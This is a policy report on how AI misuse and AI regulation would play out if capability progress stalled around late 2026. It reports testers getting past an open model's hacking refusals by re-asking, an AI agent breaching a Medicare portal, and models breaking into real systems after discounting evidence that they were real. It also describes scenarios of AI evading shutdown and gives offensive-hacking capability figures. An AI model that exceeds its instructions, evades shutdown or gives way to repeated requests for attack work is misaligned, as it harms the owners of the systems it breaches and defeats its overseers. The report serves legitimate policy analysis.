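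Some gains are still possible at a much higher level of capability. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small change that helped an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, do better at games and computer work. The agent then cost more to run because it used more computation.

If AI stalled now, scaffolding would probably improve the best models modestly and the cheap ones a great deal. Hackers and fraudsters could build a useful tool from a small model that looks harmless when tested on its own. Defenders could do the same, but they would first have to know which small models to worry about.

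### The falling cost of a fixed capability

AI can become much cheaper to use even if its capabilities stay the same. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

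In an example from Epoch AI, a model in April 2025 had to produce about 43 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to answer about 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December 2025, a newer model needed only about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was still about a third of what it had been in April.

Costs fall because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, engineers find ways to run models with less computation, and each generation of chips is cheaper to use. Epoch AI earlier estimated that costs fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but it now regards that estimate as weaker evidence because developers may have tuned their models to the tests used in that work.

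If AI progress stalled, the cost of using AI would keep falling, but more slowly. Small models could keep learning from the best existing model until they matched it, though Epoch AI suspects there is a size below which no model can be a good general agent. Chips would also keep getting cheaper, and at the rate Genewein and colleagues give, that alone would more than halve the cost of a task in two years. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, and much of that capacity would remain if developers stopped training better models.

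Lower cost matters especially to criminals, because a hacker who attacks a hospital a thousand times needs to succeed only once. Spending more on computation also lets the same model do more. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a research summary site, describes a test in which researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the hacking tasks it had failed, using up to 10 million tokens on each. The length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work.

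### Open-weight models that nobody can recall

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses those powers if it publishes the weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, because anyone can then copy the model, run it in private and remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused to carry out hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

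The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. It had earlier put the gap in general capability at about four months.

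Some of these figures may make the open models look better than they are, because developers can train on public test questions. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests. The US government's testers at CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it came out, but that it was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

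In a stall, open-weight models would have a fixed target. If developers kept closing the gap at anything like the recent pace, everything the best closed models could do would be free to download within about a year, and perhaps much sooner. Home users would soon be able to run similarly capable models themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

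The last step may be harder. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat them. If a shortage of money caused the stall, the companies that give their models away would have less money too, and some might stop doing so.

If open models do catch up, they will gain dangerous skills that closed models already have. AISI tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks. One of its two simulated attacks has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model for the first 11 steps and then got stuck. In May 2026 a version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both attacks. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so they overstate what AI could do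 to a well-run network such as a bank's. They better represent a small organisation with no security staff.

Open models can make hacking cheaper. On shorter hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and calculated a price of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. The saving was smaller on the long attack, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 for an estimated $46 instead of $85.

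Open models have also begun to shorten the time defenders have to respond. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code is public before users receive the update. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to work out from such fixes how to exploit the flaws. The model produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

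Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. They could both be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put an open model to work within hours and most hospitals don't.

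### Two pairs of stories about slow progress

Two British government scenarios show how much AI misuse could vary at the same level of capability. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both give AI's capability the lowest score, 1 out of 5, but misuse is mostly under control in one and widespread in the other. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are constructed stories, not findings. It chose the scores below and then wrote narratives to fit them, so the stories can suggest causes but can't prove them.

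| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access (5 = most open) | 3 | 5 |
| Security (5 = safest) | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

In Slow Burn, AI-enabled cyberattacks are common, but defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and new software contains far fewer flaws. Agents sometimes delete emails or fall under an attacker's control, but the consequences are limited. In Open Frontier, AI can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers are generally ahead of defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, some of which gather resources and evade shutdown.

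The difference between the two scenarios has three causes. First, open-weight models in Open Frontier perform almost as well as closed ones, and most businesses use them because they are cheap. Second, businesses in Open Frontier give AI more access and more freedom to act, while businesses in Slow Burn are more cautious because they worry about reliability and legal liability. Third, there is more conflict in Open Frontier. A clash in East Asia has cut the supply of chips, states attack each other online, and Western rules have little effect on the Chinese companies whose models most of the world uses. Cuts to safety research can't explain the difference, because investors make them in both scenarios.

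Some harms grow even in Slow Burn, and good defences against hacking do nothing to reduce them. Hostile states send AI agents to argue with voters before elections, fake videos undermine trust in the news, and many young people rely on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance.

In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good data, investors lose interest, and by late 2026 AI has nearly stopped improving. The leading company then bets on one last enormous training run. In one of the scenario's two endings, "A bright winter", the run produces only modest gains. Technology shares crash, but people keep using AI and have time to get used to it. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have strong defences.

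In "Decentralised mayhem", the gamble works and produces a model that can act reliably over long periods. A rival soon publishes the weights of a comparable model with protections meant to prevent misuse, but outsiders have broken those protections by December 2027. Hackers use the model to attack shops, delivery companies and town councils with ransomware, which locks up victims' files until they pay. Governments eventually ban the publication of large models, but by then nobody can take back the copies.

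This pair is a weaker test of what happens when capabilities stop improving, because AI improves again in the second ending. It still shows how a plateau could make governments complacent. Policymakers treat the breakthrough as an isolated success, see open models as a cheap way to run public services, and ignore calls for regulation until the attacks begin.

The scenario is also out of date, which makes its second ending more relevant. It assumes that agents in 2026 lose their way on long tasks, and the trouble starts with a model that no longer does. In AISI's tests, a real model could already carry out a long simulated attack from start to finish in May 2026. An actual stall at the end of 2026 would therefore begin with capabilities closer to those in "Decentralised mayhem" than to those in "A bright winter". It is still unclear how soon such a model will be free to download and who will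 have prepared by then.

### Harms already on record

The clearest documented harm is hacking. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude in a large espionage campaign. They broke the attack into small steps, and the model carried out 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic said the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The company could see this only because it ran the model itself, and nobody could detect a similar campaign in the same way if the attackers ran an open-weight model on private computers.

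Fraud is more common and harder to measure. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake of a colleague. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) reports a June poll in which 17% of US adults said a scam had cost them money. The poll covered all kinds of scams, and nobody knows what share involved AI.

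Data is also limited on the use of AI for blackmail and for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Bengio and colleagues conclude that cases of both are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. This makes it hard to tell whether these harms are growing now, let alone whether they would grow if AI progress stalled.

AI agents have also caused harm by going beyond their instructions. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems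 during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

These incidents did limited damage. They happened under the supervision of the companies that made the models, and those companies could stop them.

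### Which harms would fade, and which would grow

Attacks on well-defended software are the most likely to fade. During a stall, a company with skilled engineers could use the best models to find and fix flaws in its own code until few remained. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. The number of attacks might rise at first, as open-weight models caught up, and then fall as defenders ran out of flaws to fix.

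Attacks on schools, hospitals and small councils would probably grow for longer. Attackers would get cheaper and better tools within about a year, whereas replacing old computers and hiring security staff can take several. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that governments pay for this work, but admit that governments have done little so far. A stall would give governments time, but it might also remove the sense of urgency.

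Fraud would probably grow too, because it no longer depends on better AI. Cloned voices and fluent messages in the victim's language can already fool people, and lower prices would let criminals contact more of them. Banks could limit losses by delaying unusual payments, and the public would become more suspicious, so the growth might eventually stop.

Sexual deepfakes would persist, because people can make them without a frontier model and victims have no technical defence comparable to a software update. How common they became would depend on whether existing or new laws reached the people who make and host them.

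Emotional dependence on AI would probably spread as use grew, because existing systems are enough to cause it. Developers that could no longer sell smarter models might also try to sell more engaging ones.

Harm from agents that exceed their instructions is the hardest to predict. During a stall, companies would learn how a particular model tends to go wrong and could limit what it was able to access. They would also deploy many more agents, with access to more valuable things, and some would be open-weight models that no developer monitored. If each agent became half as likely to cause an incident while the number of agents grew tenfold, there would still be five times as many incidents.

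## Which rules would still be useful in a stall?

How a stall would affect a rule depends mostly on what triggers the rule. Some duties begin when a company uses AI to decide who gets a loan, and they matter for as long as companies do that. Others begin when a developer trains a more powerful model, and they would rarely apply if nobody trained one. Many AI laws contain both, so in a stall some of their clauses would go unused and others would apply more often than before.

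### Use rules

The EU's AI Act bases its main duties for everyday software on a system's purpose, regardless of how advanced the system is. A company that sells a tool for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment must manage the risks, check its data quality, keep logs and let a person oversee the system. These duties begin to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A screening tool that wrongly rejects applicants in 2030 does the same harm whether it runs on a new model or one from 2026.

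A stall would make such rules easier to write and enforce. Standards bodies can take years to agree how to test a system for accuracy, and while AI is improving quickly, the finished standard may describe software that few people still buy. If models stopped changing, the standard would stay relevant. An inspector who learned how a model fails in one hospital could also apply that knowledge in the next. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy proposals for Europe, predicts that governance in a plateau would concentrate on deployment, through liability, sector-specific standards and ways of checking that content is authentic.

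Some rules on how AI is used hardly depend on progress. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Image models have been good enough for both purposes for years. The ban can stop companies from selling such apps, but it will do much less about a person who runs a modified image model at home. More people could do that as home computers improved, so the ban might become less effective during a long stall.

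Rules for AI agents would probably become more important, because companies would keep deploying more agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that two members of the US House announced in September 2026. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. An organisation that runs thousands of agents needs to do all of this even if next year's agents are no more capable.

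### Would the law that already exists be enough?

Many harmful uses of AI were illegal before AI made them possible or easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already crimes. Discrimination law applies to a biased hiring tool, data protection law applies to a chatbot that leaks medical records, and a manufacturer may be liable for a dangerous product that contains AI.

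A stall would strengthen the case for relying on general law, because courts would have time to catch up with AI. The usual complaint about general law is that courts need years to decide how an old principle fits a new technology, by which time the technology has changed again. If AI stopped improving, a ruling on one chatbot would still be a good guide to the next.

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, oppose laws aimed at the catastrophic risks of much stronger AI because they think such laws would come too early and address the wrong targets. The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing their work in the online journal Jotwell, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone who agrees with them about superintelligence could still want new rules for the systems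 already in use.

History also suggests that a normal technology can need laws of its own. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, agrees that AI is normal and compares cloud computing with the American railways. At the start of the twentieth century, railway companies had 90% of the coal market, and first the states and then Congress passed laws against discriminatory pricing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have about two-thirds of the cloud market, and Ramzanali says that cloud companies give firms they have invested in priority over other startups. He proposes old remedies, such as requiring providers to treat customers equally or to separate their businesses. Legislators would still have to apply these remedies to the cloud, as earlier legislators had to apply them to railways.

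The best reason for specific rules is that general law usually depends on people knowing they have been harmed. An applicant whom a hiring tool ranks last gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant. The Australian government learned only after months that an AI agent had breached its Medicare portal. Rules that require logs and incident reports give victims and courts the evidence they need to use general law. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 combine specific rules with general law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants existing civil liability to remain, so that a company that followed every AI rule would still pay for damage caused by its carelessness.

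Liability also works badly when the damage exceeds what a company could pay. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill from June 2026 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a developer that is already close to bankruptcy. If AI stalled because investors had pulled out, more developers would be in that position.

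General law is therefore probably enough for fraud and harassment, where the main problem is catching people. It is not enough where victims cannot tell what happened, or where nobody could pay for the damage. During a long stall, courts would settle more of the questions that fall between these cases, and governments could then move some special AI rules into ordinary consumer or employment law.

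### Developer rules

Three American states now have laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including training done after pretraining. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

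The EU's AI Act has a separate tier for the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model to the tier based on its capabilities.

| Law | Whom the main duties cover | Main duties |
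|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of others with comparable capabilities | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
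| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

In a stall, developers would have fewer new models to evaluate before release and fewer changes to make to their safety frameworks. But incident reports would probably increase as people used AI more. They would also be easier to interpret, because a rise in incidents would have to come from wider use, cheaper access or careless operation rather than a stronger model.

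Annual audits would still be useful in a stall because they check the company, which can change a great deal even when its models are the same as last year's. A developer that had lost its investors might cut its security staff or stop monitoring for misuse, and an audit could reveal that before it led to an accident.

Political bargaining made the RAISE Act better suited to a stall. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to replace its text with wording from SB 53, dropping measures on potentially harmful models and higher penalties. Supporters of the original bill thought this gutted it, and they had a strong case if AI was about to become far more dangerous. If AI stalled, though, the transparency duties left after such a rewrite would be the most useful ones.

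### How a fixed compute threshold behaves

SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk tier both rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this method because it keeps the burden on the best-resourced developers, but calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. As algorithms become more efficient, reaching a given capability takes less compute, so the level of risk at a fixed threshold changes over time.

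A compute threshold can apply to no new models even while AI improves. OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations if the company had scaled it up as it had earlier models. A law that applied only to ever larger pretraining runs would not have covered this advance.

Anthropic's models are a more striking example. In March 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, published a message from the company saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic told him that future models would be much bigger. Yet on December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had still used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer, according to the Chinese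 technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), adds that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

SB 53's threshold therefore misses many of the models it was presumably meant to cover. Anthropic would remain a covered developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties that apply to each frontier model would not apply to its smaller models. Regulators also can't rely on outside estimates to find out which models qualify. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the Commission can decide to include a model that falls below it.

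In a stall, cheaper computation would bring more developers above a fixed threshold. At the rate Genewein and colleagues give, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. A developer that could afford a run of 10^25 operations at the start of a six-year AI winter could therefore afford one of 10^26 by the end on the same budget.

Better algorithms would let equally capable models fall below a compute threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year. Suppose a model took 10^26 operations to train just before the stall. At that rate, another developer could match it with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later, and with less than 4 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a stall, since researchers would have less money and run fewer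 experiments. But even if efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, matching the model would take less than 10^25 operations within six years.

A compute threshold could therefore cover more and more models while missing some of the most dangerous. An inexperienced developer might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model no better than GPT-4, and the EU's rule would cover it. A skilled developer might match the best models in the world with a fifth of that computation and fall outside the rule. Regulators would then spend their time on the company with the weaker model.

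Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A collapse in spending would lower that number, but a stall with a technical cause might not, because developers behind the leaders would still want to catch up and could find the chips to do it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

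CFG recommends that the EU consider raising its threshold as frontier models use more compute. That would keep the list of covered models short if training runs continued to grow. In a stall, raising the threshold would be a mistake because the best models would be getting cheaper to reproduce. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that raising it could be a mistake even now. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude many of the best available models.

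Legislators could instead combine a compute threshold with a financial one. Anthropic has proposed that federal rules should cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In a stall, this would exempt the hundreds of small developers that cheap computation had brought over the compute threshold. It would also exempt a small company that gave away the weights of a very capable model and earned almost nothing from it. A developer might fall outside the rules because it had cut its research budget, unless it still earned more than $500 million a year from AI.

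Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and would regulate large AI companies as companies, much as financial regulators supervise banks. One of their reasons is that technical definitions soon go out of date when the frontier moves fast, which would matter less in a stall. Another is that capabilities and risks come increasingly from scaffolding and from the computation spent on running a system. That reason would matter more in a stall, because those would be the main remaining sources of improvement. Like a revenue test, their approach has the weakness of depending on the risky developers being large.

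Anthropic also suggests reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing compute with tests of capability. Such tests would work well in a stall, because examiners could settle on a list of dangerous abilities and check each new model against it. While AI is improving, they have to keep inventing harder tests.

### A quiet frontier or a crowded one

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that existing frontier rules would remain workable in another AI winter, because there would be "few new frontiers to govern". Regulators could keep using what they had learned about supervising a handful of companies and their best models. On this view, laws are most at risk when progress is rapid and comes from an unexpected direction, as it did with reasoning models.

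This is a good argument about the leading companies, because they would still be few, their closed models would change slowly, and each year's reports would build on the last. It applies much less to everyone else.

Caputo himself describes how a limit on pretraining could bring more companies to the frontier. Leading companies would no longer need to buy as many of the best chips, so chip prices would fall and newcomers could afford to train comparable models. Researchers might leave to start their own companies. Investors who could no longer predict which developer would win might spread their money across many. A regulator used to watching a few well-known companies would then have to watch many unfamiliar ones in several countries.

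He treats this as a different future from an AI winter, but the same forces would operate in both. The cause of the stall would determine which force dominated. A war that destroyed chip factories would make chips scarce and keep newcomers out, so the existing rules would fit fairly well. A loss of investment would make chips cheap but leave few people willing to pay for training, although existing open-weight models would still circulate. A technical limit would produce the most crowding, because investors would still have money and every developer behind the leaders would know that the frontier had stopped advancing.

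A government could reduce the work by grouping models. Caputo suggests monitoring models with similar sizes, risks or test scores together, and tracking the main research methods where following every company is impossible. Grouping would be easiest in a stall, because dozens of models would be copying the abilities of the same few leaders. Caputo also thinks China may be best prepared for a crowded frontier. Its Algorithm Registry began in 2021 and now includes frontier models, which suggests the government believes it can keep track of very large numbers of systems.

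### Development limits

Limits on building stronger AI would be the least useful rules in a stall. For instance, Amodei's waiting period would never begin if no model improved greatly. It would also impose almost no burden.

It is less clear how useful the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose would be in a stall. WLRN quotes a summary that defines the banned systems as those that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. If AI stalled well below that level, the bill would ban systems that nobody could build. But a stall at the end of 2026 would leave models that already surpass most people at mathematics and programming. A court that read the definition broadly might apply the ban to systems that millions of people were using, so legislators would need to specify how many human abilities a system must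 match to be banned.

Several other American proposals combine control over development with control over existing systems. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down advanced systems or cutting off their users. In a stall, the power to halt a training run would mostly go unused, but the ability to shut down a system would still matter, for example if criminals found a new way to turn a two-year-old model into a hacking tool. Shutdowns would not work on open-weight models.

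Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a similar blocking power and a duty of care for AI companies, in a bill that would also override state AI laws. A duty of care would apply to old models as well as new ones. The June draft in the House would have restricted states less. It would have barred them for three years from legislating on how companies build AI but left them free to regulate its use, which would be the more useful power in a stall.

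Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that don't rely on compute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes them as common thresholds, based partly on perplexity, that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki did not say where the first threshold should be. The thresholds would be industry commitments, but a legislature could write the same measure into law. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better basis than compute because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

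Kaplan objects that developers can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. According to IT之家, he compared OpenAI's published figures with Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the index. The later o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. He also warns that developers could learn to game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

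Kaplan would combine several kinds of evidence rather than rely on a single limit. These include tests of finished models, direct checks of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies. Only the checks on finished models and companies would be of much use in a true stall.

### State capacity

Governments would still need people who understand AI in a stall, partly because nobody knows everything that existing models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that standard tests limit how much computation an agent may use, so a test from 2026 may understate what a model can do when a well-funded attacker runs it for a month. As computation became cheaper, testers would have to retest models that had not changed.

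A stall would also let slow institutions catch up. The appliedAI Institute estimates that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is more than a year behind the technology. The office has to speed up to keep that gap from growing while models improve, but it could close the gap at its present speed if they stopped improving.

CFG blames slow hiring and low pay for much of the shortage of AI expertise in government. The Dutch government's scientific council spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI that does not mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. By contrast, Britain recruited former OpenAI and DeepMind staff into its AI Security Institute within months. CFG rates in-house expertise as valuable "even in Plateau", its stall scenario, although with lower stakes. Hiring would probably be easier if the stall came from a loss of investment,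 because skilled people would be out of work.

The June draft of the House bill would have given CAISI, the US testing centre, a basis in law and $300 million over three years. The bill's transparency and audit duties and its freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If AI progress had stalled soon after the law passed, Congress would have had to vote on renewal with very few new models to cite.

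### Two attempts to find measures that suit every trajectory

Two European organisations, CFG and the appliedAI Institute, have each tried to identify policies that would be worthwhile however AI develops. Neither set out to test AI regulation alone.

CFG began with more than forty options, drawn from its scenario work, an earlier study of Europe's position in AI, and other policy papers. Seven staff members independently scored each option for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in five scenarios ranging from a plateau to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. They also stated their confidence in each option and chose their top ten. CFG kept the twenty that did well across the scenarios. It flagged an option as potentially controversial, but did not automatically reject it, if three or more evaluators saw serious drawbacks in some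 scenario or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred.

CFG classifies seven of the twenty options as legislation, nine as funding and four as a mixture. That makes the list sound more regulatory than it is, because the legislation includes a common European capital market and faster permits for data centres. Only three options concern rules for AI, and none of them would create a new restriction. One would harmonise national rules so that a system approved in one country could operate in others, and another would clarify and streamline EU digital law. The third would promote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which most leading American developers have signed, as a model for other countries.

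The appliedAI Institute listed measures to address the effects it expects AI to have on jobs, security, education and other fields. It calls a measure "no-regret" if Europe would need it whether AI progress plateaus, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The others are conditional, which means they become critical mainly if AI keeps improving. The summary lists 19 no-regret and 12 conditional measures, but the full inventory lists 20 and 13.

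Only one of the 20 no-regret measures, "mandatory AI monitoring", looks like a rule for AI developers, and even that may amount to state capacity, since it is modelled on a British government testing body. The rest include retraining workers, attracting foreign researchers and helping small firms adopt AI. Two others, a system of verified digital identity and a way of taxing the value that AI agents create, might need legislation, but neither regulates how AI is built or used in the way the four kinds above do.

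| Type of measure | CFG's 20 options | appliedAI Institute's 20 no-regret measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 3 | 1 |
| State capacity | 2 | 3 |
| Investment, training, tax, diplomacy and other measures | 15 | 16 |

Rules for AI make up four of the forty measures, and state capacity another five. Another reader might put two or three measures in different rows, but investment and training would still dominate. The two exercises don't show that regulation fails the test of being useful in every future, because both assume the AI Act is already in place. They cover what Europe should add to its existing rules, and a government with no such rules might get a different list.

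CFG's method also favours measures that few people would oppose. CFG sought options that strengthen Europe's position, and says it preferred feasible ones to those that are politically difficult or useful mainly in one scenario. Limits on development would do poorly on both criteria, even if they worked well. The evaluators all belong to one organisation, and CFG describes their scores as indicative.

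CFG judges four options especially valuable in a plateau: research on making open-weight models harder to misuse, public education combined with tools for detecting fake media, harmonised rules for deployment, and clearer digital law. Two of the four concern regulation, a larger share than in CFG's full list. But in CFG's plateau, AI keeps improving steadily with diminishing returns, which would count as a slowdown by the definitions used here.

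The appliedAI Institute's list has a different weakness, which is that it gives little guidance on what to drop in a stall. The institute puts the probability of a plateau at only 5%, so by its own estimate most of its conditional measures have a 95% chance of becoming relevant. The method therefore barely distinguishes them from the no-regret measures. The institute has not yet set up the expert panel it plans to consult, and it intends to lead five of the no-regret measures itself.

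Some of its classifications also look out of date. It classes preparing for cyberattacks by AI agents as conditional, yet such attacks were already happening in 2025. It also classes rules for approving AI in healthcare as conditional, although hospitals would go on installing existing systems throughout a stall. Both measures would be worth having on every trajectory, given the level AI has now reached.

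The table below sets the four kinds of regulation against three trajectories, assuming that any stall begins at roughly the level of late 2026.

| | Stalling | Continuing | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rules | Very useful; technical standards stay current, and courts and inspectors have time to catch up | Very useful, but need regular updating | Still needed for everyday harms, but too slow to be the main protection |
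| Developer rules | Incident reports and audits stay useful; release reports become rare; fixed compute thresholds catch the wrong models | Useful throughout, with thresholds reviewed every year | Vital for seeing what companies are doing, especially if they cover models used only internally |
| Development limits | Mostly idle, apart from powers to shut down existing closed systems | Useful if tied to tests of dangerous abilities | Potentially the most important, and the hardest to design and enforce |
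| State capacity | Useful for retesting old models and for catching up | Useful, though agencies struggle to keep pace | Essential, and hard to build in time |

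## What does it cost to regulate a technology that then stalls?

A rule can be useful during a stall and still do more harm than good. Companies spend money complying with it, and people may wait longer for products that would have helped them. The rule may also stay in force after the reason for it has gone. These drawbacks are hardest to defend if a government has legislated for superhuman AI and progress then plateaus, because the protection was not needed.

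### The argument that drastic measures backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this worry in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to become far more advanced rather than stall, but they think its effects on the economy and society will unfold over decades, as electricity's did. After researchers invent a better method, companies still have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, since better software allowed more driving, which supplied more data. But this took over two decades because mistakes on a road can kill people.

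If superintelligent AI is coming, a government might want to restrict control of it to as few organisations as possible and monitor them closely. If AI is an ordinary technology, the main dangers come from people using it for their own ends, and spreading access and power widely is the better defence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a compromise between these approaches is unlikely to work, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other. They object most to "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, bans on open-weight models and export controls on chips.

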